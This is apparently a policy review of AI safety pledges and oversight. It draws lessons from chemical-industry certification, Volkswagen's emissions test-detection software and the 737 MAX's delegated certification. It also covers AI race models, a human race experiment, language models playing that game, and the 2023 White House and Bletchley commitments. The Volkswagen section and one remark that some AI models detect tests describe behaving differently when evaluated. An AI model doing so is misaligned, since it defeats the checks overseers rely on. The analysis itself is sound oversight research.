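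Later evidence does not support that conclusion. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed small improvements but would probably have detected a large one.

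One explanation is that the auditors certified management practices, and a plant with well-kept procedures can still release a great deal of pollution. Li and colleagues also note that by 2002 government regulation had caught up with what the programme required, which left less for it to add. They suggest that companies already had good reasons of their own to avoid accidents. Independent auditors can establish that a company is doing what it promised, but if the promise contains no limit on pollution, the company can pass the audit without polluting less.

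The same problem could arise with AI safety frameworks, since a developer writes its own thresholds and an auditor may have nothing else to judge the developer against. Adverse selection is less obvious because most of the leading developers have published a framework, so having one does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Carmakers faced a numerical limit on emissions and a regulator that could keep their cars off the market. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds.

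In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. Diesel cars were an important part of the company's plans for the American market. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. They wrote software that recognised the emissions test from its published schedule. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the car released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

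Volkswagen sold these cars as "clean diesel" from the 2009 model year. In about 2012 some of them developed hardware faults, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software monitor the steering wheel angle to make detection more reliable. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

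The discovery began with engineers at West Virginia University, who had no official powers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, paid them to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. They drove three cars carrying portable measuring equipment over five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while the third generally complied, except on hills. The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens.

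The engineers had checked all three cars for fault codes, because a faulty car could give a high reading on the road, and found none. More importantly, in the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, the two Volkswagens released 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, against a limit of roughly 0.04. Cold engines could not explain the gap between the road and laboratory results either, because the engineers started the road tests with warm engines. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned that results from three cars might not apply to others.

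Publishing the discrepancy did not force Volkswagen to explain it. The EPA and its Californian counterpart tested the cars themselves and asked the company increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, according to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees gave them data and presentations that blamed the discrepancy on innocent technical problems. In September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, the company admitted that the cars had software designed to cheat emissions tests. A car with such software cannot legally be certified for sale.

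According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, and a court convicted it on three felony charges. The company also had to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added checks for cheating software to its testing programme, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Europe had begun moving to road testing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) gathered results from 15 diesel cars, most of them from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new models.

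### Tests that companies can see coming

A published test holds every manufacturer to the same conditions, allows other laboratories to repeat the result, and provides the fixed method of measurement that a legal limit needs. But manufacturers also know exactly when the regulator will be measuring. The road tests were cruder, and their results varied with traffic, hills and the driver. They worked because the discrepancy was far too large for these factors to explain, and because Volkswagen's software had not been built to recognise road tests.

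Test results can mislead even when nobody cheats. Diesel vehicles generally release more nitrogen oxides on the road than in certification tests, and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition lists possible reasons other than cheating, including engine settings, poor maintenance and inadequate test procedures. Toyota broke no rule when it strengthened the side of the RAV4 that testers crashed. A good result under known conditions is therefore weak evidence about other conditions, even when the company is honest. Regulators can get better evidence by keeping the standard test for comparison and adding others that the company cannot predict. The problem is harder with AI models, because some detect tests even though nobody programmed them to.

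### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul aircraft with new engines that used less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus that included the A320neo. In August Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead of replacing it. The new version, the 737 MAX, was the twelfth variation on a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967.

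Updating an old model was quicker than designing a new one, and it could save airlines money on training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 should need only "Level B" training, which does not require a flight simulator. Any new system that pilots had to practise using would put that objective at risk.

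The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if the aircraft appeared to be climbing too steeply. A fault in a single sensor could set it off. Boeing did not tell pilots that the software existed.

The FAA had the strongest powers of any inspector in these three cases. It could refuse to certify an aircraft and could ground one already in service. But it had delegated much of the detailed certification work to Boeing, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. Selected Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while staying on the company's payroll. The executive who led this group was also Boeing's vice-president for the safety of commercial aircraft.

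Delegation is practical because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and a government agency would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. The danger is that the regulator comes to depend on the company for its understanding of the product. The Department of Transportation OIG, which audits the FAA, found in February 2021 that this had happened with MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The OIG also found that the arrangement did not ensure that the Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf were independent enough.

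The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 one flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators did not ground the aircraft until after this second crash.

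### What the inquiries established about pressure

Official inquiries give uneven support to the account that Airbus got ahead, Boeing hurried the 737 MAX and 346 people died as a result.

The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating, received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They concluded that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions, that its managers had not been open with the FAA, and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". Production pressure was one of the report's five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the investigators relied on whistleblowers to find that the schedule pressure was visible to everyone working on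 the aircraft. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, but the nonpartisan Department of Transportation OIG also referred to concerns about undue pressure on Boeing's delegated employees.

There is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed, but its effect on particular decisions is harder to establish. The House investigators named it as one reason why Boeing missed chances to make the design safer, alongside faulty technical criteria and assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Engineers can make those mistakes without being in a hurry. The auditor mainly attributed the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS to poor communication and to guidance that did not properly cover new technology in old aircraft, and both problems could have arisen without that pressure.

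Competition from the A320neo is a plausible contributing cause of the crashes, but the inquiries do not show how much it contributed. It clearly helps to explain why Boeing updated the 737 when it did, and the promise of cheap training gave the company a reason to play down MCAS. But nobody can observe how Boeing would have designed the aircraft without a rival. Studies of the chemical industry could compare the programme's members with hundreds of companies outside it, while the 737 MAX is a single case with no comparison group.

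Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee an aircraft manufacturer chose for the work, and it prohibited the manufacturer from interfering with those employees. Manufacturers also had to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. These changes address the weaknesses the inquiries documented, but the people doing the checks still work for the manufacturer.

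Boeing had meanwhile been trying to get the 737 MAX back into service. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, so the problem of independence had reappeared in the tests of the remedy. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft. A later audit found further weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

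### Limits of the comparison

These cases are well known because something went wrong and somebody found out, so they cannot show how often pledges or inspections fail. The harm was also measurable. Chemical plants had to report what they released, engineers could measure a car's exhaust, and nobody could hide a plane crash. King and Lenox said a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers do not report the harm their models cause in any comparable form. If their promises had as little effect as Responsible Care had on pollution, it could take much longer to find out.

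The number of companies also matters. The chemical association had about 180 members and could easily overlook one that made no effort. Only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks, and journalists and rivals watch most of them closely. A small group can find it easier to maintain a common standard, as the nuclear utilities did through INPO with a regulator's backing.

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers worked under settled tests and binding law. The limit for nitrogen oxides and the method for measuring them were established, so once the software was discovered, it was clear that Volkswagen had broken the rules. AI evaluators have no agreed limits of that kind. Even settled rules can miss a serious danger, as they did with the 737 MAX, where the auditor found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

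Binding law also affects how a company gives way to pressure. When Volkswagen found the emission limit too expensive to meet, it could not rewrite the limit, so it resorted to fraud. An AI developer that finds its own safety framework too expensive to follow can often revise it instead. Competition may therefore do more to weaken AI developers' promises than to make developers break them in secret.

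## What models and experiments say about safety in a race

In a mathematical model of a race, a researcher can remove a rival or add three more and calculate how the outcome changes. Nobody can do this with real events, such as by rerunning Boeing's decisions of 2011 without Airbus. A model's results follow from its assumptions, so it cannot establish how dangerous the real race between AI developers is, but it can help to identify which circumstances matter and whether each makes the race safer or more dangerous. Experiments test whether people in a race behave as the models assume.

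### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

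Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

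If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so loses less by cutting safety. With greater enmity, each has more to gain from beating the others. A large μ makes teams safer because skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins when capabilities differ widely.

Knowledge changes these choices. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it is weak, since it has little chance otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its margin over the second team and cuts safety just enough to stay out of reach, so a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

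| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capability, but at the lower enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but if teams know only their own capability and μ is 6, going from two teams to five at e = 0.5 lowers it from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

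Teams in this model choose once and never see what the others have chosen. They can learn that a rival is strong, but not whether it is being careful, and they cannot reward it for being careful.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Real developers release one model after another and watch what their competitors do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time would slow down without a government making them. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier".

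| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | Each firm's speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) |
| A₁, A₂ | Each firm's capability, which is the sum of its past speeds |
| X | The safety threshold: how much capability safety research and institutions can cope with |
| g | The rate at which X rises, between 0 and 1 |
| D | The higher of the two capabilities minus X |
| λ | The hazard, or rate of disaster: zero until D is positive, then λ₀ + φ(D) |
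| λ₀, φ(D) | The jump in hazard on crossing the threshold, and the part that can grow with distance above it |
| α | How strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability |
| β | How strongly its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows; β is smaller than α |
| r | The discount rate, at which firms mark down future profits |

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability). A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and this is the only harm they consider. The risk depends on the leading firm's capability, whether or not that firm is still advancing, so a leader that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

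Fudenberg and Koh compared a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance together at speed g, which carries no risk. A firm that falls behind races to catch up. A leader somewhat above the threshold may pause, perhaps after racing a little further, but if safety is too far behind, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting.

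Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and both firms start level with it. Measured in years of current profit, the value of each course to a firm is:

joint pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

If the hazard grows with distance, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. This is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

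### A worked example

If r = 0.10 a year, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.4, joint pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 years of current profit. At a hazard of 0.01 a year, joint racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01), or 16.7 years, and both firms prefer it. At a hazard of 0.05, joint racing is worth only 10 years. Joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.03.

A hazard of 0.03 a year means a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. With these numbers, firms that care only about profit would not slow down until the risk reached about that level. A firm that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

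Comparing the two values shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but they may not reach it. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. They found two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The first is 0.03 in the example. The second depends on α itself, and is 0.054 if α is 0.09 and β is 0.04.

- Below 0.03, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. A firm that races forever is sure of at least the joint-racing value, whatever its rival does, so it won't settle for less.
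- From 0.03 to 0.054, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.054, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down for a while and avoiding some of the risk.

The middle region is easiest to understand by supposing that each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. At a hazard of 0.05, the same profit formula gives these values to the firm making the choice:

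| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Firm races | 13.2 | 10 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 10, although each would get 12.5 if both slowed down. A firm that slows down alone does worst, because its rival's capability keeps the hazard at 0.05 and its own profits fall.

Firms that can respond to each other can avoid racing. If both pace for as long as the other does, and both race forever once either breaks away, a firm that breaks away can expect about 10, not 13.2, so it keeps pacing. But the same firms would also keep racing if each expected the other to race. In this region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, not on the technology or the market.

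### Why hidden models make restraint harder

A firm can't respond to a rival speeding up until it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay, L, between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival first sees it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L(1 − g) and keeps it after its rival starts racing too.

The delay the firms can tolerate depends on how much they gain from pacing. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.05, joint pacing survives delays of up to about 21 years. At 0.035 the limit is just under three years, and at 0.031 it is about six months. Developers do keep models to themselves for months, so secrecy could determine whether pacing lasts when the firms are close to indifferent between racing and pacing. Above the second cutoff the delay doesn't matter, because a firm doesn't benefit from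 racing even if its rival never responds.

This version assumes that hidden models are harmless until the firm deploys them. That is too optimistic, because an accident or theft could happen before then.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The two results are compatible because they involve different uses of the information. Teams that choose only once can use it to judge how much risk they must take to win. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check whether the other is keeping to a safe pace. A ranking of developers by capability mainly helps them judge how much risk to take, while a prompt report that a developer has exceeded an agreed pace helps its rivals check compliance.

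### Competition for the prize and the shared risk

Companies in these models race partly to get ahead of their rivals and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Gan tried to separate the two motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), which models three companies during a "takeoff" period. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

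In Gan's starting scenario, three companies put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule setting the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6 per cent. Even a common rule that could delay completion by at most 12 months would cut it to 47 per cent.

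Removing both motives lowers the probability from 75 to 6 per cent, a drop of 69 points, but the share due to each motive depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the probability falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so competition for the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the drop. If each company first has to count all of the risk that its own research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and competition for the prize accounts only for the remaining fall from 33 to 6, or 39 per cent of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the motives reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

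These percentages are outputs of a model, not measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. This method therefore attributes to competition any speed that the model's other motives don't explain. If real companies hurry because they underestimate the danger, or because their governments want them to, the method would wrongly count that haste as an effect of competition. With a catastrophe probability of 25 per cent instead of 75, competition's average share drops to 44 per cent, so even the ranking of the two motives is uncertain.

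The effect of adding companies is in line with the earlier model. In Gan's model, companies put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), using a different approach in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly found that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. They also found that above a certain market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though each expects to end up worse off.

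### An experiment with people

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other player. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

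Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback for making unsafe moves, and a setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 per cent group who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

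In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, they can expect 61 points each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and only 7 in the 90 per cent group. Both players do clearly better by staying safe in the last two groups, but either can easily exploit the other. A player who makes a single unsafe move against someone who stays safe wins the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, this carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and is worth about 99 points.

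Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict their behaviour. Players in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gambles did not predict how they played.

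Players in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, which was just different enough from the other groups to be statistically significant. However, the researchers added this group months after the others took part, and 69 per cent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer significant from the second round on.

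The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rivals. In one of the main calculations, the odds of an unsafe move were 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. Someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time. In a calculation that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless people happening to be paired with each other.

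The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the player's first move. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were behind were less likely to choose unsafe development again.

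The experiment also couldn't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. One player's setback did no harm to the other, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would ruin them both.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Although GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to that of people, its choices followed a different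 pattern. People's behaviour varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 responded much more sharply to the danger than people did, almost always choosing unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

These choices may not reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not get the same full check, so how well they understood the race is unknown. Their choices also depended on the wording of the instructions. Telling a model that its executive liked risk, instead of disliking it, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

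Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These results don't support the prediction that more competitors mean less safety, but they are only weak evidence against it, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. They also give little reason to treat language models as stand-ins for companies, even though such simulations are cheap to run.

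### What carries over to real companies

The most useful idea for understanding AI developers is that a firm's restraint can depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Anthropic has argued that one developer cannot solve a collective problem by stopping alone, and the worked example supports this up to a point. A firm that slows down while an equal rival keeps racing loses money and leaves the danger unchanged. If the leader slows down, however, it reduces the danger until its rival catches up, because the leader's capability sets the level of danger. Gan found that if one of three companies cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would slow from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that bound all three.

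A developer can have good-faith reasons for adopting a competitor clause, which lets it change its protections according to what rivals do. In the worked example, joint pacing depends on each firm being ready to race if the other does. But such a clause can only protect restraint that already exists. If every developer believes the others are racing, the clauses allow all of them to race. The copying in the experiment suggests that one careless release could also set off more.

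Disagreement about the danger is a much greater obstacle to joint pacing than the models account for. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that both firms know the hazard and can see where the safety threshold lies, but real developers publicly disagree about these risks. If one firm in the worked example believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.01, the second firm values racing at 16.7 and pacing at 12.5, and it can get the racing value whatever the first firm does. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to prevent joint pacing, even if both firms are honest and can see each other's work.

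Companies also have less reason to avoid many harms than these models suggest. The hazard in the worked example includes only disasters that would end both firms' profits. The risk of a fraud or cyberattack that hurts thousands of strangers but leaves the developer in business would hardly affect its choice of speed. Similarly, crash ratings gave carmakers little reason to protect people in the other car.

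None of the papers measured how much time a developer gains by cutting its safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers are tempted to skimp on safety only when doing so is likely to change who wins. A few weeks of testing may matter little to a company that is a year ahead but a great deal to one whose rival is about to launch. The models therefore predict that safety promises will come under the most pressure when the leading developers are close together, which can be checked against the record of releases.

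### What a testing body would have to change

A test affects the outcome in these models only if it changes something the companies respond to. Several of the quantities are partly within a testing body's reach:

| Quantity | What a testing body would have to do | Position of the British and American bodies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before rivals learn of progress (L) | Inspect internal models and report on them promptly | Mostly voluntary access, often shortly before release |
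| Speed of safety progress (g) | Find weaknesses early and help to fix them | They pass on findings, which developers may ignore |
| Hazard, as companies judge it (λ) | Produce evidence that all the companies accept | No agreed scale or method |
| Reward for getting ahead (α and Gan's prize) | Stop or delay the sale of unsafe models | Usually no power to do so |

Testing shortly before release does little about the first of these, because the company may already have had the model for months and its rivals don't learn a confidential result. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have access like an employee's. The assessors would not have to publish technical secrets, but they would need to be able to tell other developers, quickly and credibly, whether a company was keeping to a pace that all of them had accepted. Without such an agreement,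 the same access could reveal how close the race was, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model encourages the leader to take fewer safety precautions.

Faster progress on safety can change the outcome without any agreement. In the worked example, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is 0.035. If better testing and research raised g from 0.4 to 0.7, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.015 and 0.027, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A testing body would have to contribute a lot to safety research to have that effect, and finding a way around one company's filter is a small part of that work.

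Tests that convinced a sceptical company that the hazard was 0.05 rather than 0.01 would make joint pacing possible. Tests that found less danger than the companies had feared could have the opposite effect, which would be appropriate if the tests were accurate. In both cases, the companies would have to trust the tester more than they trusted their own staff.

Gan applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Gan concluded that the accord could make the race safer but would not slow it, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. If audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even with the extra capability research the companies would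 do in response. The same safety effort would reduce the probability to 4 per cent if the companies were also under a common rule on speed. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, the companies again sped up, which cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

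## The first pledges and how far companies kept them, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises to the White House, the first major ones AI companies had made to a government. The seven companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

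The companies made eight commitments. They promised red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangers, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward people who reported flaws. The other four dealt with labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, reporting publicly on models, researching social harms, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

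The July promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind the leader could therefore release a model much better than its last one without the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

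### The agreement at Bletchley Park

The British government wanted to test models itself before the public could use them. It hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A few days earlier, leading developers had published their safety policies at the request of the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023).

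On the second day of the AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test "the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

The published text was much vaguer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release, but the statement lists no models, deadlines or terms of access. In the government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the new British institute,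 but neither promised to give it unreleased models.

Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, gave MPs a fuller account six days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. He also said the agreement was not binding and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Clifford later took a senior role at Anthropic, according to a letter from Onwurah, who now chairs the committee.

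| | Chair's statement | Sunak's speech | Clifford's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The "next generation" | "New AI models" | The next generation, expected in 2024 |
| Who tests | Governments of the countries where companies develop the models, working with others | Governments and companies together | Governments, including national-security staff |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before release | Before release |
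| Terms of access | None | None | Still under negotiation with three companies |
| Legal force | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Clifford also explained why the promise might be hard to keep. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months after finishing it in the summer of 2022. He thought this had worked only because OpenAI had no significant rival then, and that with its next model "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large".

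Others described the agreement with more confidence. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted a campaigner who praised the testing commitments but warned about the power of a few companies. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, said that government officials would examine the companies' models. But UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. In December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in another oral evidence session that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow testing before release.

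### Missing access in 2024

Three months after the summit, the companies and the government were still working out what the tests involved. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which draws on a Financial Times report. The government replied that it would expect companies to take "any relevant action ahead of launching", as quoted in MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. That would have been a much bigger promise than allowing a test, and the chair's statement contains nothing like it.

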